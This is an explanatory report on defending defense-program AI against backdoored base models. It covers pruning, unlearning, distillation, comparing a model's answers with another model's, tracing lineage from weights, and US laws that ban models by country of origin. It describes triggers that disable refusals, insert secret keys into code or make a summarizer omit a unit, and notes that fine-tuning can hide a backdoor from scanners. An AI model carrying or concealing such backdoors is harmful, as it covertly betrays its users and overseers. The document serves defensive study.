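Pruning deletes parts of a model, on the theory that a backdoor sits in units that ordinary inputs hardly activate. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) runs clean inputs through a network, deletes the units that respond least, and fine-tunes the rest on clean data. It stopped most backdoors that forced one particular label. For a traffic-sign backdoor meant to cause any wrong label, it cut the attack success rate from 99% to 29%.

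Some backdoors use the same units as the model's normal task, so pruning cannot isolate them. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested pruning on networks that process data from event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames. Deleting units until accuracy fell by 4 points did not reliably weaken the backdoor.

Pruning makes language models much less capable. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested pruning on a backdoor that stops a model from refusing harmful requests. Deleting half of the attention heads, the parts that relate each token to earlier ones, cut the attack success rate from about 21% to 10%. Deleting half of another type of layer cut it to 7%. But the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by about a quarter, to between 43% and 45%. Random guessing would score 25% on this four-option test, so the model lost more than 40% of its lead over guessing. The same pruning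 failed to remove another backdoor, which changed the sentiment of answers, and sometimes made it stronger.

The best method for choosing which attention heads to delete also depends on the trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) compared six methods and found that one worked best when the trigger was a sentence structure, while two others worked best when it was a writing style. A defense program that doesn't know the trigger can't tell which method to use.

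Removal methods harm clean models too. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) applied eight of them to small image classifiers trained on almost no poisoned data. Seven lowered accuracy by 0.13 to 5.7 points, and the eighth ruined the model. Fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.8 points when the defender had 1% of the clean training data and by 0.3 points with all of it. Military programs usually have few labeled images, so their loss will probably be closer to the higher figure.

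### Unlearning a known trigger

Unlearning trains or edits a model to drop a particular behavior. If a scanner or a captured document reveals the trigger, the program can insert it into ordinary prompts and fine-tune the model to answer them normally.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, instead edit the weights without any training. They start as MacDiarmid and colleagues did with their probes, by subtracting one set of average activations from another, here for prompts with and without the trigger. After some adjustment, this gives a direction b, a list of numbers scaled to length 1. In its simplest form, the edit to a layer's output weights W is

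W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

The term bᵀW measures how strongly the layer can push the model's activations in the direction b, and the subtraction removes that push. If b were (0, 1), the edit would set the second row of W to zero and leave the first row unchanged.

This simple edit made the model answer harmful requests 14 percentage points more often, because the backdoor's direction overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse them. Kim and colleagues therefore changed the method to protect four refusal directions, which reduced the increase to about 6 points in the same test.

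They compared it with four other methods on six backdoors in each of two models with about 4 billion weights. Before removal, every backdoor worked on nearly every triggered prompt. CROW trains a model to keep its activations similar from one layer to the next. BD-VAX compares clean and backdoored versions of a model to find suspicious parts, suppresses them, and fine-tunes the result. The table gives the average attack success rate after removal and the change in scores on ordinary tests.

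| Method | Needs the trigger | Gemma 3: attack success | Gemma 3: ordinary scores | Qwen3: attack success | Qwen3: ordinary scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' edit | Yes | 2% | −0.5% | 5% | −0.7% |
| Training on triggered prompts with normal answers | Yes | 29% | +0.7% | 30% | +1.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 69% | +0.8% | 65% | +2.0% |
| BD-VAX | No | 38% | +1.6% | 28% | +3.9% |
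| CROW | No | 5% | −14.8% | 63% | −4.5% |

Most of these averages cover results that differ widely between backdoors. Training on triggered prompts cut four of the six backdoors to 1% or less in both models. The other two, which made the model insert a secret key into code, still worked on 84 to 92% of triggered prompts. The training prompts were general instructions and probably included too few coding tasks to remove that behavior. Kim and colleagues' edit removed the code backdoors completely, but a backdoor that made the model refuse ordinary requests still worked up to 15.5% of the time because the edit preserves refusals.

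The apparent gains in ordinary scores should be interpreted carefully because they are measured against the backdoored model, which may have lost ability when the researchers planted the backdoor. Xu and colleagues found a related problem in a standard benchmark for image models, where three of the sixteen attacks use a training schedule that never reaches its final stage. Some removal methods seem to improve those models, but they also seem to improve a clean model trained on the same schedule.

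### Unlearning an unknown trigger

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) plant a second backdoor with a trigger of their own, then train the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. Backdoors with the same purpose change a model's activations in similar ways, so removing the dummy backdoor can also disable the hidden one.

One test of the dummy method used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and three hidden backdoors that made it obey harmful requests. The triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean style and a sentence structure. The dummy method cut the attack success rate from 78–93% to 1–7% without lowering the quality of the model's answers, while fine-tuning on refusals left the rate at 24–88%. The dummy method also worked on a Mistral model, but answer quality fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale.

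The defender has to guess what the attacker wanted the model to do, because a dummy backdoor that made the model insult its user did not reliably remove one that made it obey harmful requests. Iwahana and colleagues did not test the defense against an attacker who expects it.

Bouger and colleagues, some of whom work at the defense company Thales, saw the same kind of spillover among the eight backdoors they had planted together. Training a Llama model to ignore the trigger that made it switch to German also stopped it from switching to French. But removing the other kinds of backdoor hardly affected two that made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". All eight triggers had the same form, so part of the spillover may come from the model learning to ignore phrases of that form.

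Other methods that don't require knowing the trigger work on some models and fail on similar ones. Li and colleagues retrained five backdoored models on 50 examples of refusing harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from 56% to 6% in one Qwen model and rose in the other four. They also tested BEEAR, which searches for a change to the model's activations that produces harmful answers, then trains the model to resist it. BEEAR cut one backdoor's success rate from 52% to zero in a Qwen model, but a Llama model still complied with 55% of triggered requests, down from 88%.

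A program may apply backdoor removal to many clean models, so removal should do them little harm. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a removal service that suppresses the parts of a model resembling known backdoors, and reports that clean models kept their performance. This result does not show how well the service works on backdoors unlike the ones it was built from.

### Retraining and distilling into a fresh model

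Further training on clean data can help, as with the Llama backdoor that faded after 100,000 harmless examples. The most extreme option is to train a new model from random weights, which keeps nothing from the suspect model but is far beyond most programs' resources. Distillation is an intermediate option, in which a new model (the student) learns from the suspect model's outputs.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, studied why unlearned abilities come back. They trained a model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean with further training. A little fine-tuning on Korean text quickly restored the ability. An untrained student model distilled from the suppressed model relearned Korean much more slowly. They also developed a version that uses less compute, which partly scrambles the suppressed model's weights with random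 noise and then repairs them by distillation. At its strongest setting, it matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% of the compute. This might prevent a suppressed backdoor from returning, as one did after the pirate training, but they did not test backdoors.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor trigger designed to survive distillation. Their teacher models refused 99 to 100% of prompts containing the trigger. Students trained on the teachers' written outputs refused about 1% of triggered prompts, much the same as before training. Other students were trained to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. When the training prompts were ordinary instructions, these students refused 57.5% of triggered prompts on average and up to 85.5%, although they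 had never trained on the planted refusals.

A program should therefore distill from the teacher's written answers, not its output probabilities. Even distilling from probabilities does not transfer every backdoor. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found that six existing backdoors had success rates below 6% in student models, while one designed to survive distillation reached about 60%. The distillation data must also be trustworthy. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, planted a backdoor in a student image model by poisoning the distillation images, even though the teacher was clean.

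A teacher model's written answers can still pass on to the student anything that shows in the teacher's ordinary behavior. In Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, student models gained about 5 points on a science test when their teacher had been trained on questions from it. A political slant could spread the same way.

Their students were existing pretrained models, which could have backdoors of their own. An untrained student avoids that risk but needs far more text, about 160 billion tokens for 8 billion weights at the ratio Souly and colleagues used. If a program already has a trusted student model, it could fine-tune that model on its own data without the suspect teacher, unless the teacher is much better at the task.

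### Whether anyone can verify the removal

If the trigger is known, testers can compare attack success rates before and after the treatment. They should use prompts from the real task, because general questions could have missed the code backdoors that survived in Kim and colleagues' study.

A program that doesn't know the trigger cannot test whether a hidden backdoor has been removed. It can plant a dummy backdoor and confirm that the treatment removes it, but the hidden one may remain. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, fixed-sentence backdoors survived the removal of other backdoors from the same model. Scanning the treated model helps little, because fine-tuning can hide a backdoor from a scanner without removing it. The program therefore has to plan for the possibility that the backdoor is still there.

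### Filtering inputs and comparing answers

Rewording every input before the model receives it can break a trigger that depends on exact words, a writing style or a sentence structure. It does much less against a trigger based on topic, because the reworded input is still about the same topic. Li and colleagues, for example, planted a backdoor designed to add a line of code when a request concerned the programming language Python. The backdoor worked on 64 to 72% of those requests and on at most 1.5% of comparable requests about other subjects.

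Rewording can also damage the input by changing a number or a place name. Another language model usually does the rewording, and it should not be derived from the suspect model.

For images, the equivalent is to remove the region that contains the trigger. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) cut suspicious regions out of the model's attention, which reduced attack success to nearly zero with little loss of usefulness. The test assumed a perfect detector of triggered images, which no program has. Methods that altered the pixels instead left the model almost useless on triggered images.

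Another option is to compare the suspect model with one of unrelated origin. *CleanGen* (2024) does this word by word, substituting the second model's choice whenever the suspect model gives a word a much higher probability than the second model does. The second model can be weaker, and the method still worked when that model had a different backdoor. If both models share the same backdoor, however, both will give the planted answer a high probability and the comparison will miss it.

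This method suits backdoors that add something, such as an insult or a malicious command, but it would probably miss an omission. If the army's summarizer left out the 7th Bridging Company, it would go on to the next unit, and the second model might assign those words a fairly high probability. Comparing the facts in two complete summaries would work better.

### Isolation, permissions and human checks

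Network isolation means running the model on computers that cannot reach outside servers. It blocked the upload that Cohere saw and would have stopped the password thefts in the coding-agent experiments. Isolation does not keep triggers out, because they arrive in documents that staff load onto the network.

Restricting permissions limits what the model can do inside the network. A summarizer only needs to read one report and write one draft, so the operating system should block it from running commands, deleting files or opening the rest of the archive. Staff should also give the model each report separately. If they put 50 reports into one prompt, a trigger in one could affect what the model writes about the other 49.

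A human check helps only if the person has information that the model did not produce. An officer who reads a fluent summary without its source cannot tell that it omits a company. The table shows what each measure does when the trigger has reached the model and the backdoor works.

| Consequence | Unrelated second model | Network isolation | Restricted permissions | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
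| Data sent to an outside server | Little help | Blocks it | Limit which data the model can reach | Works if a person approves each transfer |
| Harmful command on a local computer | May reveal it before it runs | No help | Block commands the task does not need | Works if a person approves each command |
| Flawed code | May reveal it | No help | No help | Needs code review and testing |
| Missed or mislabeled target | May reveal it | No help | No help | Needs someone looking at the picture |
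| Slanted or incomplete summary | May reveal it | No help | No help | Needs the source document |

### An offline summary tool with a suspect base model

Suppose the army's summarizer runs on an isolated network, and the staff learn that its base model comes from a supplier they distrust. They do not know about "late orchard inventory" or the missing company. The rules require the model's summaries to name every unit in a report.

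The staff could try a dummy backdoor. They would invent a phrase, train the model to omit some other unit from its summaries of 200 reports containing that phrase, and then retrain it on the same reports with complete summaries. Nobody has tested this against backdoors that cause omissions, and the staff would have to guess that an omission was the attacker's aim. Any loss in summary quality would be measurable. If the share of good summaries fell from 96% to 94%, they would get 40 more faulty ones in every 2,000. They cannot measure the effect on the hidden backdoor, so they should assume that it still works on 95% of triggered reports.

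Isolation and tight permissions already prevent the tool from leaking the reports or damaging files, but they don't stop it from leaving the 7th Bridging Company out of the summary. An ordinary search program can help by checking each report for every name on the army's list of units and flagging any that the summary lacks. It needs no AI or knowledge of the trigger, but it misses misspelled names and doesn't detect when the summary gives the wrong location for the company.

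For errors of that kind, the staff could have the suspect model and an unrelated one fill in the same form with each unit's location, strength and equipment, then use software to compare the entries. Suppose each model makes a mistake in 4% of ordinary reports, independently of the other. The forms would then disagree on about 7.7% of reports, or 15 out of 200 a day, which an officer could check against the sources. If a backdoor falsified the location in 95% of triggered reports, the comparison would flag about 91% of them. The real figure could be lower, because a badly written report may cause both models to make the same mistake.

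Some reports are too important to leave to this process. Before a commander plans a river crossing, for example, an officer should read all the original reports on bridging units, flagged or not. The staff should also store every report with its summary and record which version of the model wrote the summary. If someone discovers the trigger phrase a year later, the staff can search the stored reports for it and redo the affected summaries.

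## Tracing which base model a system descends from

The army staff in the last example learned that their summarizer's base model came from a supplier they distrust. Many programs would have trouble finding that out, because developers rename, merge and compress models as they pass them along. Even the company that sells the finished tool may not know which base model it came from.

### How a model loses its origin

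Suppose a Chinese company publishes a base model called Heron, which contains the summarizer's backdoor. Heron reaches a US defense contractor's summarizing tool in four steps.

| Step | What happens | Where the record can break |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fine-tuning | A university group trains Heron on engineering reports and uploads the result as Techwriter | The group names Heron as the parent, but the website does not check this |
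| 2. Merging | A hobbyist averages the weights of Techwriter and another Heron fine-tune, and uploads the mixture as Meridian | The description mentions Techwriter, but the hobbyist leaves the field for the parent model empty |
| 3. Compression | Another user stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and uploads the smaller file as Meridian-Mini | The new page names only Meridian |
| 4. Packaging | A software company in Virginia builds Meridian-Mini into a tool and sells it to the contractor | The data sheet says "US-hosted language model" |

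Nobody in this chain has lied, and the contractor can truthfully tell the army that it bought the tool from an American company. The merge in step 2 probably doesn't dilute the backdoor much, because both merged models inherited it from Heron.

Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, but it doesn't require uploaders to name a parent model or verify the ones they name. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a measurement that more than 60% of the site's models document no parent. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that companies rarely keep records of how they alter models after downloading them.

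### How common Chinese base models are

In February 2026, 70% of new models derived from the leading open-weight language models had a Chinese parent, up from 10% in November 2023, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen was the parent of 69% of all the new derived models. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 that month, so the figure may be a little high for a typical month, but Qwen's share had been at least 40% since May 2025.

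Lambert and Brand counted fine-tuned models and LoRA adapters on Hugging Face whose uploaders had named one of about 1,500 tracked models as the parent. They left out copies repackaged to run on personal computers and anything with five or fewer downloads. The 70% is therefore a share of uploads, so an adapter with six downloads counts as much as the model behind a popular product. Because the count relies on uploaders naming the parent, it would also miss Meridian.

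The count assigns each parent to the country where its publisher has its headquarters. NVIDIA counts as American, but some models in its Nemotron family started from Qwen weights. A fine-tune whose listed parent is one of those models would also count as American.

Several Western companies have built products on Chinese models. *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) also names DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. These are civilian products, but a defense contractor's programmers might well use a commercial coding tool.

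### Declared records and signatures

The simplest way to trace a model is to ask its supplier. Many developers publish a model card, a page describing how they made a model and what it is for. An AI bill of materials is a more formal list of components, which the House report that Smalley describes also recommends. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it should cover the base model, any merges, the main datasets, any models that wrote or graded training data, and everyone who can still access or update the system. The list is reliable only if the supplier is well informed and honest. Cisco warns that people can fake the documentation on model-sharing sites or remove details from it.

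Cryptographic signing protects a record from tampering. A developer signs the hash of a file with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this developer signed exactly this file. But a signature on Heron does not cover Techwriter, which has a different hash. To cover the whole chain, each party would have to sign a statement giving the hash of the file it started from, what it did, and the hash of the result. The army could then follow the hashes from Meridian-Mini back to Heron. If any step is unsigned, the army cannot follow the chain past it. A signature also cannot show that a statement is true, so a company that wanted to hide its use of Heron could sign a false claim to have trained its model from scratch.

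### Comparing weights

Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a descendant's weights still resemble its parent's. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads about half a million weights from each type of weight table, at the same positions in both models, and calculates the cosine similarity between the two sets. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool combines this similarity with three other measurements and reports a match only if the estimated probability is at least 90%.

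In tests on real models whose developers had documented the parent, the tool picked the right parent for all 13 models in the main test and raised no false alarm in 107 comparisons between unrelated families. With a sample that small, the actual false alarm rate could still be almost 3%. In two cases scored separately, the tool found no match for a model whose developers had extended an existing one from 32 layers to 48, and it gave no verdict on a model that used an unsupported type of compression.

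Merged models need an extra calculation. If a merge takes a share α of one parent's weights and the rest from the other, each merged weight is

y = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the parents' weights at the same position. If these are 2.0 and 3.0 and the merged weight is 2.3, α must be 0.7. The tool fits the shares to all its sampled weights at once. For a merge with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The user has to supply the possible parents, though. When Bin Adil and Aamir left out a model's true parent, the calculation gave 44% of the weight to a grandparent.

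Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its weights without changing what it does. Each block of a language model contains a table W_in that feeds a set of internal units and a table W_out that reads them. Shuffling the units, with a permutation P, changes both tables but not their product:

(W_out P⁻¹)(P W_in) = W_out W_in

Comparing the tables directly could then miss the match. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares the products instead, after subtracting a component that training produces in all models of this type. On test models with about 30 million weights, its score separated every descendant from every independent or distilled model. The two models must have the same number of layers and the same width, and the score cannot show which model came first.

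Thakur and Khoury declare a match if the score is higher than for any independently trained model in a comparison set. With n such models, the false match rate is guaranteed to be at most 1/(n + 1). Seven models guarantee only a rate of at most one in eight, and a limit of 1% would require 99 independently trained models of the same shape, which may not exist.

A false match can start a public dispute. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that a pattern in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro had a correlation of 0.927 with the same pattern in a Qwen model. Pairs of unrelated models usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Qwen, and the group's analysis disappeared from the web. Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

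### Cisco's study of Nemotron and Qwen

In August 2026, Cisco and the company VAIL tested whether a model's ancestry can still be detected after another company has retrained and renamed it. Chang and colleagues chose Nemotron because NVIDIA documents which of its models started from Qwen, which from Meta's Llama and which from NVIDIA's own base models.

Chang and colleagues used two methods. The first was Cisco's tool, which can also compare architectures and tokenizers (the vocabulary and rules that split text into tokens), but they used only its five measurements of the weights. The second was VAIL's method, which runs each model on fixed inputs and turns the scores it gives to possible next tokens into a fingerprint. For every Nemotron model, they found the 15 most similar models in Cisco's catalog and the 100 most similar in VAIL's, and counted how many were Qwen models. The table gives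 the average share of Qwen models, with the range across individual Nemotron models in brackets.

| Documented base of the Nemotron model | Qwen share, comparing weights | Qwen share, comparing outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (7–33%) | 28.1% (0–54%) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (7–33%) | 20.4% (1–38%) |
| Llama | 0.0% (0%) | 3.9% (0–18%) |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalog | 12.0% | 14.9% |

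Both methods put the three groups in the expected order, and such a clear ordering would very rarely arise by chance. But the ranges overlap so much that this count cannot classify an individual model. In Cisco's catalog, a Nemotron model with five Qwen models among its 15 nearest neighbors could have started from Qwen or from NVIDIA's own weights. A buyer with one suspect model would do better to compare it directly with each possible parent.

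The output method found more resemblance to Qwen among NVIDIA's own models than the weight method did. NVIDIA has documented that it used Qwen models to write some of its training data, which might explain the gap, but Chang and colleagues could not rule out that differences between the catalogs caused it.

They conclude that a publisher's country is a poor guide to a model's technical ancestry. An American company published AceReason-Nemotron-7B, one of their Nemotron examples, but built it from one of China's Qwen models, which another Chinese company, DeepSeek, had trained on the outputs of its own R1. Cisco points out in its summary of the study that if someone found a backdoor in an upstream model, an inventory organized by publisher could miss affected models like this one.

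Of these technical methods, only output comparison can be used on a closed model. The contractor in the invented chain has Meridian-Mini's file, so it can compare the model directly with Heron if anyone thinks to include Heron among the candidates.

### Distillation and subliminal learning

Comparing weights reveals a distilled model's base but not its teacher, because the student keeps its own weights rather than taking the teacher's. Researchers disagree about whether such a model descends from its teacher. Thakur and Khoury count a student trained from fresh weights as unrelated to its teacher, while Chang and colleagues count formal distillation as lineage but exclude ordinary training on text that another model wrote. What a legal ban covers likewise depends on how the statute defines a derivative.

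For backdoors, the teacher model matters less than the base model, since ordinary backdoors rarely pass to a student through written answers. But other traits can pass through unrelated data, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 as "subliminal learning". *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls and have it write lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned only on those numbers then names the owl as its favorite animal more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found that this required the teacher and student to share a base model.

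A simplified version of their theoretical argument shows why a shared base helps. Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and those of the base, and J the table of how much each output number changes with each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the base's by about JΔ. A student that starts from the same base and takes one step of size η toward the teacher's outputs changes its weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between that change and Δ is

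Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η|JΔ|²

which is never negative. On any input, even a list of numbers, the step moves the student toward the teacher or leaves it no further away. A student with a different base differs from the teacher in many other ways, so the argument no longer applies.

Later experiments found that a trait can pass from teacher to student without a shared base model, but does so far more often with one. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small students on number lists. When teacher and student were the same model, the student favored the teacher's animal more than any control did in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When they came from two different model families, this happened in 14% of runs, with a median gain of 2.5 points. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student trained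 on a Qwen teacher's numbers named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, but a Llama student did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and Ai2's OLMo.

Ordinary text can carry more than numbers can. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), a teacher model with a hidden preference for a target such as the United Kingdom wrote short answers. The researchers removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns or that another model judged even slightly favorable to the target. Tang and colleagues report that preferences passed to other model families through text filtered this way.

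There is less evidence that a backdoor can be passed on this way. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested a backdoor that makes a model answer in French when the prompt contains a female name. After distillation on unrelated data, the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The student's backdoor was weak, but filtering the data for French or names would not necessarily have stopped it.

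If a contractor fine-tunes a clean copy of Llama on text from a suspect Llama model, a weight comparison will correctly identify the base as Llama but will not reveal the riskier connection to the suspect model. A bill of materials should therefore record both the teacher, which generated the training text, and the base of the student trained on it. Knowing the base also helps with inspection. Amjith and colleagues identified the hidden trait of nearly every student by calculating which words the changes from the base made more likely. They tested this on one 8-billion-weight model and on simple traits such as a favorite animal or color.

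### Chinese models distilled from American ones

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* lists the six companies they named: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok since 2024, spreading requests across many accounts and resellers to avoid detection. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports the claim that Moonshot distilled 18 American models to train its Kimi K2 and K3.

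Distillation is also a normal technique. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Google makes its fast Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, and that academic researchers often distill from major companies' models. The agencies acknowledge that distillation has legitimate uses but object to the scale and the evasion.

If the accusation is right, some Chinese models learned part of their behavior from American ones, and an output comparison might find that a model from Beijing resembles Claude. That resemblance would be no reassurance about backdoors, because Moonshot would still have controlled Kimi's weights until release and could have planted a backdoor after the distillation.

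## Laws that ban AI models by country of origin

A program that traces its model to a Chinese developer may have a legal problem as well as a technical one. The main US ban on Chinese AI in defense depends on who developed a model, so it can apply even if the government has not found a backdoor. The ban is narrower than many summaries suggest. It automatically covers DeepSeek and its parent, High Flyer, but the Secretary of Defense decides whether it covers Alibaba and other Chinese developers.

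### What section 1532 covers

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count it among the few bills that must pass, which makes it a convenient place for rules on AI. Section 1532 of the act for fiscal 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws, has the full text under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*.

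The section defines two terms with confusingly similar names, "covered artificial intelligence" and "covered artificial intelligence company", and attaches different duties to them.

| | Covered AI | AI from a covered AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Who develops it | DeepSeek, High Flyer, and any company that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or holds at least 20% of | Any AI company that is on one of two US government lists, has its domicile in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or is under unmitigated control or influence from one of them |
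| Duty of the Secretary of Defense | Require its removal from the department's systems and devices by January 17, 2026 | Consider, by the same date, whether to exclude it as a national security risk |
| Duty of contractors | Do not use it in performing a defense contract | Do not use it if the Secretary issues guidance against it |

The two lists are the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List and the US Defense Department's 1260H list of companies it considers part of China's military-industrial system.

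Several summaries merge the two columns. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) both describe a ban on DeepSeek, High Flyer and systems from all four countries. The law firm Freshfields writes that the provisions mainly target DeepSeek and High Flyer, but treats "covered AI" as a broader category that takes research into a developer's ownership to identify. Two summaries from the same Georgetown research group also differ. AGORA's summary limits covered AI to DeepSeek and High Flyer, while ETO's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* adds companies on the lists and companies under foreign influence.

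The text supports the narrow reading because the definition of covered AI names only DeepSeek, High Flyer and companies tied to High Flyer. If the automatic ban already reached every Chinese developer, the Secretary would have nothing left to consider, and the separate rule for contractors, which applies only after the Secretary issues guidance, would have no purpose. Courts generally avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless.

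Contractors still have a practical reason to avoid other Chinese models. The section gives them no grace period after the Secretary issues guidance, so a company that built a product on Qwen might have to stop using the model at once.

The automatic ban affects few of the models that developers build on. In Lambert and Brand's count, Qwen made up nearly all of the Chinese share of new derived models, which leaves roughly 1% of the total for DeepSeek and all other Chinese developers combined.

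The Secretary can waive either ban case by case, on any of four grounds:

- scientifically valid research
- evaluation, training, testing or other analysis for national security
- counterterrorism, counterintelligence or other operational military activities
- mission-critical functions

The last two could cover almost any system a commander wanted to keep. The Secretary must take whatever steps the Secretary considers necessary to reduce the risk, but the section doesn't specify any.

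The section also has no penalty, no duty to report a violation and no exception for a contractor who did not know what was inside a product. Agencies usually settle such details in procurement rules. The Pentagon revised its supply chain security rules in July 2026, in *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026). The part on Chinese military companies implements six earlier statutes but not section 1532.

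### Qwen weights run offline

A US contractor can run Alibaba's Qwen weights on an isolated network to summarize documents for the Defense Department, unless the Secretary has issued guidance against Qwen. Qwen is not covered AI because neither DeepSeek nor High Flyer developed it. The section depends on who developed the model, not where the data goes, so a DeepSeek model on a laptop that never connects to a network is covered AI, just like DeepSeek's website.

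Alibaba qualifies as a covered AI company because it is on the 1260H list. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg told lawmakers on October 7, 2025, that the Defense Department had concluded Alibaba belonged on the list. In February 2026 the department posted an updated list and withdrew it within hours without a public explanation (DLA Piper, 2026). By July, Alibaba was on the list and suing the department. A federal court in California had temporarily suspended one consequence of the listing, a rule against hiring firms that share lobbyists with listed companies, but the department told its buyers to treat Alibaba as a Chinese military company for all other purposes.

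Since June 30, 2026, the department has not been allowed to award new contracts to companies on the 1260H list. This does not stop the contractor in this example, who downloads free weights and signs no defense contract with Alibaba. From June 30, 2027, the department also may not buy listed companies' products through someone else. Both bans exempt components, and lawyers could argue over whether a model built into a larger tool is a component.

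The 1260H list matters less for a company like Moonshot, which is already a covered AI company because it is domiciled in China. On the day section 1532 became law, the House China Select Committee (2025) urged the department to add Chinese makers of large AI models to the list. Listing them would bar the department from contracting with them directly, but it would not change whether their models are covered AI.

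### A US model fine-tuned from DeepSeek

Section 1532 covers AI "developed by" DeepSeek and any "successor" to it, but defines neither term. It is therefore unclear whether the ban covers a model that an American company fine-tunes from DeepSeek's weights and sells under its own name.

The seller could argue that it developed the finished model itself, and that "successor" means DeepSeek's own next version, as V4 followed V3. It could also point out that Congress's 2017 ban on products from the Russian company Kaspersky covered those it had developed "in whole or in part", words that section 1532 does not include.

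The ban probably applies to a product built on a fine-tuned DeepSeek model, because the weights DeepSeek released are AI that it developed and they are still in the product. This is clearest with an unmerged LoRA adapter, but comparing weights can usually identify the parent model even after full fine-tuning. No court has ruled on this.

The ban would probably treat similar distilled models differently depending on who trained them. DeepSeek trained a Llama model on the answers of its R1 model. The result is covered AI because DeepSeek developed it, although Meta developed the original weights. If an American company trained Llama on the same answers, the ban would probably not apply, because DeepSeek would have developed neither the original weights nor the new model. The American company's model might still pick up the tendency to write insecure code that CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek's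 distilled Llama.

NVIDIA built AceReason-Nemotron-7B on a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further. Because NVIDIA's model contains weights that DeepSeek developed, a contractor who chose it because it was American could be breaking the law.

### A subcontractor's coding assistant

A software firm writes part of a logistics system for a larger company that holds the defense contract, and the firm's programmers use a coding assistant that runs on a DeepSeek model.

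Section 1532 forbids contractors to use covered AI "with respect to the performance" of a defense contract, but does not mention subcontractors. The software firm's contract is with the larger company, not the department. By comparison, the department's ban on buying weapons-related products from Chinese military companies expressly applies to subcontracts at any tier. The department could still argue that work done for a contractor is part of the contractor's performance, so the larger company would be wise to forbid the assistant in its subcontract.

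The phrase "with respect to the performance" also limits the duty. If the ban applies to the programmers, they could not use the assistant on the logistics system, but they could still use it on a website for a bank. The 2019 ban on Huawei equipment went further by stopping the government from hiring companies that used the equipment anywhere in their business.

The section also does not cover code that the assistant has already written. A program that plans truck routes is not AI developed by DeepSeek, even if a DeepSeek model wrote every line. Any weakness in the code stays in the logistics system after the programmers delete the assistant.

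### Section 6604 and the intelligence agencies

The same act has a separate rule for intelligence agencies, in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. The Director of National Intelligence had 60 days, until February 16, 2026, to write standards requiring the removal of the "DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from these agencies' national security systems. Such systems handle classified information or support intelligence work, military command or weapons. The standards also apply to contractors and anyone else who operates these systems for an agency, and must allow exceptions for national security purposes and research.

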